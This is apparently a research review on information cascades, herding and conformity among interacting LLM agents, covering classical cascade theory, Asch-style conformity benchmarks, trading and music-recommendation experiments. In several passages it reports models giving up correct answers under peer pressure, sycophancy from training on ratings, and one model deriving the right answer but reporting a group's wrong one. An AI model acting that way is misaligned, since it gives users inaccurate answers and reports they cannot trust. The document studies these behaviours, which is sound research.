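# Information cascades and herding among interacting LLM agents

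## The theory of information cascades

An information cascade occurs when agents choose one after another and, from some point on, each copies the earlier choices regardless of its own evidence. Onlookers therefore learn nothing new from the later choices. Economists developed the theory in the early 1990s to explain fads and conformity among people. Researchers now apply it to LLM agents, which are large language models set up to make decisions or carry out tasks, because these agents often read one another's output before they answer.

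Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, give a small example. Agents running on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with public weights, decided in turn whether a user of an online platform was spreading hate speech. Each agent read a different part of the user's writing and saw the earlier agents' verdicts, but not the text those verdicts were based on. A single agent's reading pointed to the correct verdict about 80% of the time. In both plotted runs, the agents eventually all gave the same verdict, and in one run that verdict was wrong.

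An agent's private signal is the text that only it reads, which gives it evidence about the right answer that no other agent has. Its social information is what it learns from its peers' verdicts. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses the same arrangement in a medical setting. In its experiment, a model received one symptom, such as vomiting, which indicated appendicitis with a probability of 66.7% and a different bowel disease otherwise. The model also received the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, each of them right 66.7% of the time.

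Herding is a broader term that covers any case in which agents converge on the same choice because they follow one another, whether or not following is rational. Network researchers also use "information cascade" to mean the spread of a post from account to account, as in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026). In this report, the term always has the economists' meaning.

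### Three causes of agreement

Agents can all give the same answer without being in a cascade. Cascades depend on agents giving weight to their peers' choices because they infer that those peers had evidence of their own. An agent may also side with the group for reasons unrelated to evidence. Among people, these include punishment for deviance, rewards for matching others, and a preference for conforming. In a language model, a learned tendency to agree would have the same effect. Agents may also agree without any contact, because models trained in similar ways make the same mistakes.

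Different tests distinguish these causes. An agent that draws inferences should follow accurate peers more than inaccurate ones and ignore peers it knows are guessing. An agent that feels a pull to conform may follow peers regardless of their accuracy. Shared errors persist even when agents cannot see one another, so detecting them requires a baseline of answers that the same agents give in isolation. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) used such a baseline for agents that picked items from a catalogue, so that a model's own favourites would not be mistaken for the effect of earlier recommendations.

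### The model of 1992, agent by agent

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Agents decide in a fixed order whether to adopt or reject something, and adopting is initially equally likely to be right or wrong. Each agent gets one private signal, "high" or "low", which is correct with probability p > 1/2. Given the truth, the signals are independent. Every agent sees all earlier choices but none of the earlier signals, and an agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a fair coin. All agents reason correctly, and none cares about conforming for its own sake.

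Agent 1 has only its signal and follows it. Its choice therefore reveals its signal to everyone.

Suppose Agent 1 adopted. If Agent 2 has a high signal, it adopts too. If it has a low signal, the two signals cancel and it tosses a coin. A rejection by Agent 2 therefore reveals a low signal, while an adoption is weaker evidence of a high signal, since it may have come from the coin toss.

Now suppose Agents 1 and 2 both adopted, and Agent 3 has a low signal. Agent 1's high signal cancels Agent 3's low one, which leaves only Agent 2's adoption as evidence. That adoption is more likely to have come from a high signal than from a coin toss, so Agent 3 adopts despite its own signal. With p = 0.7, the two earlier choices alone give adoption about a 75% chance of being right. Agent 3's low signal lowers that to 57%, still above one half. Agent 3 would also have adopted with a high signal.

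Agent 3 would have adopted regardless of its signal, so Agent 4 learns nothing from seeing it adopt. Agent 4 therefore faces the same problem as Agent 3 and also adopts regardless of its signal, as does every later agent. The thousandth agent sees 999 identical choices that together carry no more information than the first two.

If the first two agents choose differently, their signals cancel and Agent 3 is in the position of Agent 1. The process then starts afresh, pair by pair, until the two members of a pair agree. A pair disagrees with probability p(1 − p), which equals p − p². The chance that no cascade has begun after an even number n of agents is therefore

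(p − p²)^(n/2).

For p = 0.7 that is 21% after two agents, 4.4% after four and 0.04% after ten.

The chance that the cascade is the right one follows from the same pairs. Both agents in a pair make the correct choice if the first has a correct signal and the second either has a correct signal too or has a wrong one and a lucky coin. That gives p × [p + (1 − p)/2], or p(p + 1)/2. Dividing by the chance that a pair agrees at all, 1 − p + p², gives the long-run probability of a correct cascade:

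p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

For p = 0.7 the result is about 75%. One agent alone would be right 70% of the time, so a queue of any length adds five percentage points. If 11 agents answered without seeing one another and took a majority vote, the vote would be right about 92% of the time. The same comparison at other levels of accuracy looks like this:

| Accuracy of one signal | Cascade is right in the long run | Majority of 11 independent agents is right |
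|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |
| 90% | 94% | more than 99.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column hold only if errors are independent. Eleven copies of one language model would gain less from voting if they tended to make the same mistakes, and nothing if they were always right or wrong together.

Abhijit Banerjee published a parallel model in the same year under the name "herd behavior". *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes how it differs. Banerjee's agents choose a point on a line, and only one point yields a payoff. Some agents have no signal, and the rest have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, but they don't know which. Because a near miss yields nothing, an agent does better to copy an earlier choice exactly than to adjust it towards its own signal,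 so the group can settle on a wrong point even though it has a continuum to choose from.

### Why seeing signals helps, and why cascades break

Cascades are harmful in the binary model because agents stop passing on what they know. An agent in a cascade still has a private signal as good as anyone's, but its choice no longer reveals that signal. This does not harm the agent itself, but it deprives later agents of information.

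If agents could see one another's signals as well as their choices, the loss would disappear. An agent might still choose against its own signal, but later agents would see that signal, and a long enough run of contrary signals would reverse the group's choice. By the law of large numbers, the pooled signals would eventually identify the right choice. In the example with p = 0.7, Agent 11 would decide on the basis of 11 signals and be right 92% of the time, the same as the majority vote. If each agent sees the signal of only its immediate predecessor, however, wrong cascades can still form and last forever, according to the review by Bikhchandani and colleagues. Experiments on debate can test whether LLM agents do better when they share evidence.

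The order of choosing also matters, and putting the best-informed agent first can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. Every later agent then follows the first, even when its own signal disagrees. The group ends up right 71% of the time instead of 75%, because it uses only the first agent's signal. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this problem by having its judges vote in inverse order of seniority.

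Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, it is also easy to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed this fragility in 1992. It separates cascades from conformity that depends on punishment or a preference for fitting in, which tends to harden as more people join. An agent that reasons correctly inside a cascade knows that all the earlier choices together convey only about two signals' worth of information. With p = 0.7, a public report against the crowd's choice needs to be right only 57% of the time to make the next agent's decision depend on its own signal again. Occasional public reports help a great deal over a long sequence. For p = 0.75, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that the thousandth agent's chance of being in the correct cascade rises from 81% with no public information to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand agents, and to 98% with ten.

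### Stronger signals and naive agents

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that no signal is very strong and that agents understand how much of the agreement they see is copying.

The first is easiest to see in terms of log odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of one option. Let R be the log odds that follow from the record of earlier choices, and r the log odds from an agent's own signal. By Bayes' rule, the combined log odds are R + r, and the agent adopts if this sum is positive. If no signal can exceed some limit M in either direction, then once R is larger than M, no signal can change the sign of the sum, and a cascade has begun. In the binary example, two matching choices give odds of about 3 to 1, which outweigh a single signal's odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1.

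Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that all agents eventually make the right choice if there is no limit on how strong their private signals can be. In that case, however one-sided the record of earlier choices, the next agent has some chance of receiving a signal strong enough to overturn it, so every choice is informative. An agent that follows the crowd provides slight evidence that it saw nothing decisive on the other side, while one that breaks away provides strong evidence for the other side. Beliefs therefore converge on the truth, and the agents herd without ever being in a cascade.

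In practice, convergence can be so slow that an observer could not tell it from a cascade, and no finite set of observations can establish whether extremely strong signals are very rare or do not exist. Bikhchandani and colleagues add in their review that even a small cost of obtaining a signal can make learning fail again, because an agent that already trusts the record has no reason to pay for its own evidence.

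Relaxing the other assumption makes matters worse. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied agents who treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's private signal, and so count the same evidence many times. With p = 0.7, a naive agent that sees ten matching choices would put the probability that they are right at 99.98%, while the correct figure in the binary model is still 75%. The result is a false consensus, which looks like independent confirmation but is not. It is also less fragile than an ordinary cascade, since nine opposing public reports, each as accurate as a private signal, would have to arrive before the naive agent's own signal mattered again. In Eyster and Rabin's model, agents grow confident in mistaken beliefs even when they can express their views on a continuous scale, which would normally let later agents infer what earlier ones knew.

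J. Aislinn Bohren examined a milder version in which some agents cannot see earlier choices and so act only on their own signals. If the other agents estimate the share of these independent agents roughly correctly, they learn the truth, because the independent choices keep breaking wrong cascades. If they greatly overestimate that share, they can become certain of the wrong answer, and if they greatly underestimate it, their beliefs never settle. For LLM agents, the practical question is whether they can tell ten separate findings from one finding repeated ten times.

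### People in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the binary model with people. One of two urns was used, and each subject privately saw a ball drawn from it. The ball's colour indicated the correct urn two times in three. The subjects then announced their guesses in turn and earned money if they were correct. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 periods in which earlier announcements favoured one urn strongly enough to make following them rational.

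So people do form cascades, though less readily than the theory predicts. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from a number of these experiments and found that subjects followed their own signal more often than was optimal, given how the other subjects actually behaved. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes two later studies that qualify this finding. One used more data and a modified method and found the same bias, but smaller. The other, from 2022, found it only where the private signal conflicted with the social information. Such a bias makes a person's own choices somewhat less accurate but gives those who choose later more information.

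People can also rely too heavily on their predecessors' choices. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment from 2018 in which four subjects moved at a time, so much of the agreement they saw came from copying the same earlier choices. Subjects rarely corrected for this, and on average they would have done better to ignore their predecessors altogether.

Agranov and colleagues instead had the same group guess the colour of an urn over 20 rounds, with a new signal in each. When subjects could see only one another's guesses, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When they could see the signals too, the larger groups did better, much as the theory would suggest. Unexpectedly, subjects who saw everybody's signals and guesses outperformed those who saw only the signals, although the guesses contained no further information about the urn. They relied on the guesses mainly when the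 signals were nearly balanced, and Agranov and colleagues think they may have been benefiting from other people's work in adding up the evidence. The harm in the 1992 model therefore comes from seeing choices without the evidence behind them, rather than from seeing choices at all.

### A herding theorem for LLM agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy extended the classical result to language models, proving that a sequence of LLM agents of a certain design enters an information cascade, and herds, in finite time with probability 1.

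In this design, a language model acts as a sensor that reads a text and reduces it to one of a few readings, such as a set of yes-or-no answers about its content. A separate program, which Jain and Krishnamurthy call a Bayesian engine, combines that reading with the current public belief by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the action but not the reading, so they work out which readings could have led to it and update the public belief. The proof uses the martingale convergence theorem, which guarantees that a belief updated in this way eventually settles. If readings are right 80% of the time whichever of two states is true, agents begin to ignore them once the public belief in either state passes 80%.

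In a second version of the protocol, each agent passes its reading to a fixed number of successors, who use it in place of that agent's action. The agents still herd in finite time.

The theorem assumes a lot about the agents. The possible states, readings and actions must be finite in number, and the readings must be independent of one another given the true state, though shared training could easily violate this. Every agent must know how reliable the readings are and interpret its predecessors' actions correctly. Most importantly, the Bayesian engine weighs all the social information and the language model only supplies the readings, so the result is close to the 1992 theorem with those readings as the private signals.

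Most LLM agents have no such engine. Their prompt contains their peers' answers alongside their own evidence, and the network produces an answer from all of it. Jain and Krishnamurthy fitted an economic model of decision-making with limited attention to 200 classifications by an agent based on the language model LLaMA, but they studied how a single agent judged texts, not how it responded to other agents. A model might never enter a cascade if it gave its peers' answers too little weight, and could enter one after a single answer if it gave them too much. The weight a given model puts on its peers' answers has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the theorem.

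## How one LLM agent weighs its peers against its own evidence

Researchers have used two methods to measure how much weight an LLM agent gives its peers. Some supply evidence of known reliability and compare the model's answer with the one Bayes' rule gives. Others pose a question with a definite answer, show the model a group's unanimous wrong answer, and count how often the model gives up its own correct one.

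### Evidence of known reliability

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* used three tasks. In the medical task, the model saw one symptom and the opinions of one to three other clinicians. In the legal task, it judged whether a case called for acquittal or conviction, and in the investment task, it classified start-ups as venture or conservative investments. Within each task, the private signal and each adviser's opinion were equally reliable, at 55% in the legal task, 66.7% in the medical task and 70% in the investment task. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, completed 52 cases per task three times.

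The experimenters used the answers to estimate a decision weight for each kind of evidence. A model in effect multiplies the log odds from a piece of evidence by this weight before adding them to the rest. The Bayesian weight is 1, so a model with a lower weight relies on the evidence too little, and one with a higher weight too much.

When signals were 55% reliable, the models gave more weight to an adviser's opinion (about 1.55) than to their own private signal (0.81). They treated an adviser who was right 55% of the time like one who was right 58% of the time. When signals were 70% reliable, they gave more weight to the private signal (0.85) than to an adviser's opinion (about 0.71). Labelling the adviser as a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

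The models in this experiment did not choose in sequence, but we can infer from their weights what would happen if they did, assuming that each agent always takes the side with the larger weighted sum. At 55% reliability, Agent 1 would follow its signal. Agent 2 gives Agent 1's choice a weight of 1.55 and its own signal 0.81, so it would copy Agent 1 regardless of its own signal. Agent 3 would see two matching choices and copy them too. The whole group would repeat Agent 1's signal and be right 55% of the time, compared with 57% in the 1992 model and 63% for a majority vote of 11 independent agents.

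At 70% reliability the outcome is much better. One earlier choice does not outweigh the private signal, so Agent 2 follows its own signal and its choice is fully informative. A cascade begins only when one option is two choices ahead, and it is correct with probability p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]. For p = 0.7 that is 84%, compared with 75% in the 1992 model, where agents with balanced evidence toss a coin, which makes their choices less informative.

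| Task | Reliability of each signal | Weight on private signal | Weight on one adviser | Inferred accuracy of a long sequence | Majority of 11 independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 55% | 63% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 67% | 88% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 84% | 92% |

The inference for the legal task is probably overstated. When the evidence was exactly balanced, the models still sided with their own signal 40% of the time, although the weights alone predict they never would. Some choices in a real sequence would therefore still carry information. The excess weight on advisers was also small in absolute terms. With the strongest legal evidence, the models' average stated confidence was 68%, compared with 65% under Bayes' rule. Each task also had its own level of reliability, so the subject matter could account for part of the difference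 between tasks.

### Traders who ignore earlier trades

Language models paid much less attention to their peers in a trading experiment at the Federal Reserve. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reran a 2009 study by Cipriani and Guarino, replacing the original 32 finance professionals in London with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. They act one at a time, see all earlier trades, and receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each trader states in advance what it will do on a good signal and on a bad one, which shows whether its choice depends on the signal.

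In the first version, a market maker adjusts the price after every trade. The price therefore reflects the information in earlier trades, and a trader does best to follow its own signal. The professionals nevertheless cascaded, buying or selling regardless of their signal, in 19% of decisions, and the models did so in 9%. All the models' cascades went against the trend of earlier trades, so none of them was herding. In the second version, the price moved too slowly, so herding was sometimes profitable. The professionals cascaded in 12% of decisions in that version, and the models in 0%.

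The third version fixes the price at 50, which makes it the closest to the 1992 model. The models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have been optimal in 38% of them. Hansen and Lee call a trader "rational" when it acts on its own signal, even if herding would earn more. For example, if purchases are two ahead of sales and the next trader has a bad signal, that signal cancels one purchase and leaves a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. A trader who sells at 50 then gives up an asset worth 70 on average.

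In nearly two thirds of their explanations, the models made the mistake of valuing the asset from their signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. They took earlier trades or the market trend into account in only 10% to 24% of explanations, depending on the version. This also explains why they traded against the crowd. In one run, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales in a row, and an agent with a bad signal bought because it reasoned that the asset was worth 30.

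Hansen and Lee then changed the prompt to tell the agents whenever herding was optimal. With the fixed price, herding was the best choice in 51% of all decisions, and the agents now herded correctly in 44%. With the slow-moving price, it was the best choice in 82%, and they herded correctly in 47%. Their average payoff with the slow-moving price rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Because the prompt supplied the conclusion, these results show that the models can act on advice to herd, but not that they can work out when to herd on their own. The agents also made some cascade trades that the theory does not recommend.

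The investment task described above also used signals that were 70% reliable, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part in both experiments. A plausible reason for the different results is that the investment prompt gave each adviser's accuracy as a number, while the traders had to infer that an earlier purchase reflected another trader's signal. Neither experiment tested this explanation. The traders' neglect of earlier trades has an advantage for the group, because if every trader follows its own signal, the record of trades preserves all the evidence. An observer who went with the majority of 11 such trades would be right 92% of the time, although each trader would still be right only 70% of the time.

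A small change to the setup could also disrupt reliance on private evidence. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its signal in every decision.

### A unanimous wrong majority

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of his confederates had all named the same wrong line. About 32% of answers followed the group. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted this design for language models with BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning or language understanding. Eleven models answered the questions alone and then again after six scripted peers had answered. The conformity rate is the share of questions a model answered correctly alone but got wrong after the peers answered.

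For the largest model in each of five families, the conformity rate averaged 23.5% when the peers gave a wrong answer. It rose to 31.3% when those peers had answered correctly in earlier rounds, as one would expect of an agent that judges its peers by their record. The rate was highest, at 47.2%, when the peers had been wrong earlier and then switched to the right answer. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, but the model errs in this case by departing from its peers, so the figure is better read as a measure of distrust. Larger models were generally better at resisting wrong peers. Among the Qwen2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version abandoned 95% of its correct answers when its peers were wrong, compared with 29% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

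Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a lower rate with 12 open-weight models and seven peers. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly on its own, and counted only switches to the wrong answer its peers gave. On average, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 40.8%; the other eleven averaged about 11%.

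Whether an agent should yield to its peers depends on how accurate and independent they are. These experiments gave the models no figures for either, so these rates alone do not show that the models are too compliant. If seven independent peers, each right 60% of the time, agree on a question with two options, the odds favor their answer by 17 to 1, which is enough to overrule an agent that is 94% sure of the other answer.

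Group labels changed how often models conformed, even though the evidence stayed the same. Soffer and colleagues assigned each model to Group Blue and gave its peers arbitrary Blue or Green labels. Conformity rose to 16.4% when the majority came from the model's own group and fell to 4.2% when it came from the other group. When the models were told that the study included humans, conformity rose to 17.4% with an AI majority but was 11.8% with a human majority, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without labels. People showed a stronger effect in the same direction in a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues describe. Their conformity was 58% with their own group and 8% with another.

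A single correct ally protects people well. In Asch's work it cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one and found no such general protection. Averaged over all the kinds of label they tried, the results were as follows:

| Group of the wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
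|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the majority's own group made little or no difference. An outsider who contradicted the model's group made the model more likely to adopt that group's wrong answer. If a system labels its agents by maker, a correct objection from another maker's agent could therefore backfire.

### Confidence, reasons and the direction of influence

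Conformity depends heavily on how confident the model was in its own answer. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, measured this with pairs of agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. They defined a model's self-confidence as the probability it assigned to its own answer, and the peer's "perceived confidence" as the probability the model assigned to the peer's answer. The model changed its answer most often when its self-confidence was low and the peer's perceived confidence was high. It switched 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's own second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the option the model thought least likely.

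Cho and colleagues measured how plausible the model already found the peer's answer, since the peer in these trials expressed no confidence. When a model finds two answers almost equally plausible, it makes sense for a peer's view to decide between them. Other effects are harder to justify. Models switched more often when the prompt listed disagreeing peers before agreeing ones, although the information was the same. They also switched 55% of the time when the peer was described as an expert in the subject, compared with 48% for an expert in something else.

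Peers' reasons had a clearer effect. On factual questions, models switched answers in 30% of cases when peers gave reasons and in 21% or 22% when they did not. More switching can apparently accompany better answers. When Cho and colleagues combined reasons with a graduate-degree label and the more persuasive order in groups of five, the groups agreed unanimously on the right answer to 29% of a set of hard questions, up from 18% with randomly chosen formats.

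*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compares the harm done by wrong peers with the benefit of right ones. It tested four small open-weight models on 2,500 questions with six scripted peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when the peers were unanimously wrong, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when the peers were unanimously right. With a mixed group of peers, those rates were 15.6% and 32.7%. Unanimity therefore raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points and the rate of helpful changes by 19.

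That comparison exaggerates the difference. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had a clear lead and unanimity could strengthen it less. Questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder for it, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. Weng and colleagues mostly found the opposite asymmetry. In six of the seven models they break down in detail, the share of wrong answers that models corrected when their peers were right was larger than the share of correct answers they abandoned when their peers were wrong. For the largest Qwen2 model, the shares were 56% and 29%. It is therefore too early to treat the asymmetry as a general property of LLM agents.

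Qu and colleagues also found that models switched 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to the peers' wrong answer when all the peers gave the same one, compared with 20.7% that they switched to one of the wrong answers in the mixed group. Peers can thus turn several different mistakes into one shared mistake that looks like a consensus. Models also changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said only that they were unsure, so some apparent conformity may be a readiness to change answers when asked again.

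### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers usually makes it conform less. Soffer and colleagues found that it cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Qu and colleagues found that it made models less likely to give up a correct answer when their peers were unanimously wrong, with the rate falling from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from peers who were right. They suggest that a model keeps to its earlier reasoning because that reasoning is still in the conversation when it answers again. Asking for a further round of reflection also lowered both rates, to 41.2% for abandoned correct answers and from 52.7% to 33.4% for accepted corrections.

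Agreement among reasoning models may also have causes other than conformity. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups in chat mode and reasoning mode on a well-known card puzzle. Hiding peers' answers made agreement collapse in chat mode but barely reduced it in reasoning mode, probably because each agent recognised the puzzle. On a disguised version with the same logic, the reasoning groups still agreed, mostly on wrong answers. Without the test in which peers' answers were hidden, the agreement on the familiar puzzle would have looked like herding.

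An agent can reason well and still give a wrong final answer, according to *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026). Shehata and Li asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find an identifier by following three linked facts through a log. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as an unverified first guess. Some prompts added that a team of named AI auditors, all fictitious, would check the answer and had already agreed on the wrong identifier.

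Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not adopt the wrong identifier in any condition. When the surrounding text came from software bug reports, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% without auditors to 23% with two. Its reasoning in the two-auditor runs still scored 0.68 out of 1 for use of the evidence. Shehata and Li conclude that the model often derived the right answer and then reported the group's answer instead.

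The drop in accuracy is large, but the score is weak evidence for that conclusion. Shehata and Li had a second model rate, from 1 to 5, how many of the three facts the working cited, then divided the rating by 5, so working that cited nothing would still score 0.2. A low score did not mean that the model had failed to find the identifier. With texts from another benchmark and no auditors, GPT-5.4's working scored only 0.21 even though every answer was right. Some wrong answers also differed from the auditors' answer, because the model sometimes failed to do the task. With a third set of texts, its accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt mentioned a single auditor who had endorsed nothing.

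### Conformity and training to please users

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. Since people tend to rate agreement highly, this can produce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. Models might conform to other agents out of the same habit. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* raises this possibility for its legal task, where models could have learned to side with the majority because that answer is agreeable and low-risk. The paper also suggests that models could be reproducing patterns of group behaviour from the human text they learned from, and it does not decide between the two explanations.

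Soffer and colleagues think sycophancy is a poor explanation for the conformity. Peers are third parties, and training doesn't reward the model for their approval. Sycophancy also doesn't explain why the models agreed less with Group Green than with unlabeled peers. A model trained to agree with people should follow a human majority most readily, but these models conformed most to other AIs.

These arguments count against sycophancy as the whole explanation, but it could still contribute. Soffer and colleagues note that the models may have treated unlabelled peers as human, which would make the comparison between human and unlabelled majorities uninformative. Peers' answers also typically reach a model in text that the user supplies, so a sycophantic model might treat them as a hint of what the user wants to hear.

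All 12 of their models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of tuning from those of the original training text. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues adapted Asch's experiment and found that instruction-tuned models were less susceptible to conformity, the opposite of what we would expect if learning to please were the main cause. But instruction tuning changes much more than agreeableness. A better test would compare one model before and after training on human ratings, and state the peers' accuracy in the prompt. If learning to please is the cause, the model should give its peers more weight after training, even when they are described as guessing.

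## How single choices build into herds in sequences and networks

One agent's conformity turns into herding when later agents see its altered choice and follow it. Tests with a unanimous wrong majority cannot show this, because the experimenters write the peers' answers in advance and no other agent sees the model's answer.

A small example shows how feedback can add to mild conformity. Agents who can see the running totals choose in turn between two equally good options. Each picks the leading option 70% of the time, or tosses a coin if the totals are level. In a test with a fixed majority, such an agent would look only mildly conformist, since its chance of picking the majority's option rises from 50% to 70%. In a sequence, one option eventually takes a permanent lead and ends with about 70% of all choices. The first agent chooses by coin toss, and its option becomes the lasting leader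 79% of the time. A second run with the same agents could easily end with the other option ahead.

To study feedback, experimenters therefore have to let the agents' own choices accumulate and to run the same kind of group more than once.

### Music Lab, with people and with models

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied herding among people in a 2006 study known as Music Lab. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, eight separate "worlds" displayed the number of earlier downloads and a ninth did not. Visible counts made the popular songs more popular, but the most popular songs differed between worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs by popularity than when it arranged them randomly in a grid.

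*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* adapted the design for 13 models and 168,480 agents. The experimenters generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and supplied only titles and lyrics. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. The agent then picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent acted.

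Each model supplied the agents for 17 worlds. One world, with 1,440 agents, showed no counts and served as the independent baseline for the songs' own appeal. Eight worlds of 720 agents showed the counts beside titles in random order, and another eight showed the counts and ranked the titles by them.

The main measure, divergence, is how far the songs' shares of recommendations in a world with counts moved from their baseline shares. It is the average across songs of the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, with more weight on songs that had larger shares in the world with counts. It is zero if the shares are identical. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and rules. To measure self-correction, the experimenters split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked whether the later half matched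 the baseline ranking more closely.

All 13 models diverged from their baselines once they saw counts. Their mean divergence was about nine times the human level with counts alone and about four times with ranked titles. The multiple is smaller with ranking because people's divergence rose more than the models' did. Unlike most models, people also strongly preferred songs near the top of a list, even a randomly ordered one.

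The factor of nine probably overstates the contrast. Divergence rises steeply when a song with almost no baseline share becomes popular. A song that reaches 10% of recommendations adds nearly three times as much divergence if it started at 0.1% rather than 2%. The models' baseline recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were, so they probably left more songs with tiny shares. The gap was smaller for unpredictability, which avoids this problem. Models without step-by-step reasoning were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable.

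Early choices had a lasting effect. The table shows how songs' popularity in the worlds with counts correlated with their share in the baseline and with their share among the first 30 agents or people in the same world.

| Population | Counts only: baseline appeal | Counts only: first 30 | Ranked: baseline appeal | Ranked: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (mean of 5) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
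| Other models (mean of 8) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

With ranked titles, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than baseline appeal did in all 13 models, and with counts alone they did so in 12. Early and late agents running on the same model have similar preferences, so a high correlation between their choices does not by itself prove influence. A high correlation is also harder to obtain with people, because 30 participants who each sampled fewer than four songs produce few downloads to compare. But similar preferences cannot explain the result for Gemma 3 4B with ranked titles, where later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly and their choices had little relation to what the model preferred on its own.

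Human markets corrected themselves in 15 of 16 worlds. With counts alone, the correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and with ranked titles the average change was close to zero. The model worlds might still have recovered over a longer sequence.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between divergence and a general capability index was −0.85 with ranked titles and −0.55 with counts alone. With ranked titles, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people. But models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves.

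The comparison with people is only approximate, because people heard unfamiliar bands and chose what to download, whereas the models read lyrics and made recommendations. Nobody has run the new version with human participants. Each population also used a single model, so the results may not carry over to mixed groups. The task had no right answer, so a world's departure from its baseline was not an error. The agents had their own tastes but no private signals about a correct choice, so the results are evidence of herding with feedback rather than of a cascade in the economists' sense.

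### How a post tips on a network

Everyone in the song worlds saw the same totals, but an agent on a social network sees only what its own contacts do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* examined how political posts spread among 1,000 such agents. A few agents shared a post at the start. Each of the others decided whether to share it once a contact had, and reconsidered each time more of its contacts shared it.

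The experimenters first measured how likely a single agent was to share a post when m of its k contacts had shared it, asking the model 200 times for each combination of m and k. An agent with 10 contacts, two of whom had shared the post, shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent with 100 contacts, 20 of whom had shared the post, shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Many models of social contagion would treat these two agents alike, because 20% of contacts had shared in both cases.

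An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18. The number of contacts who have shared therefore does not determine the response either.

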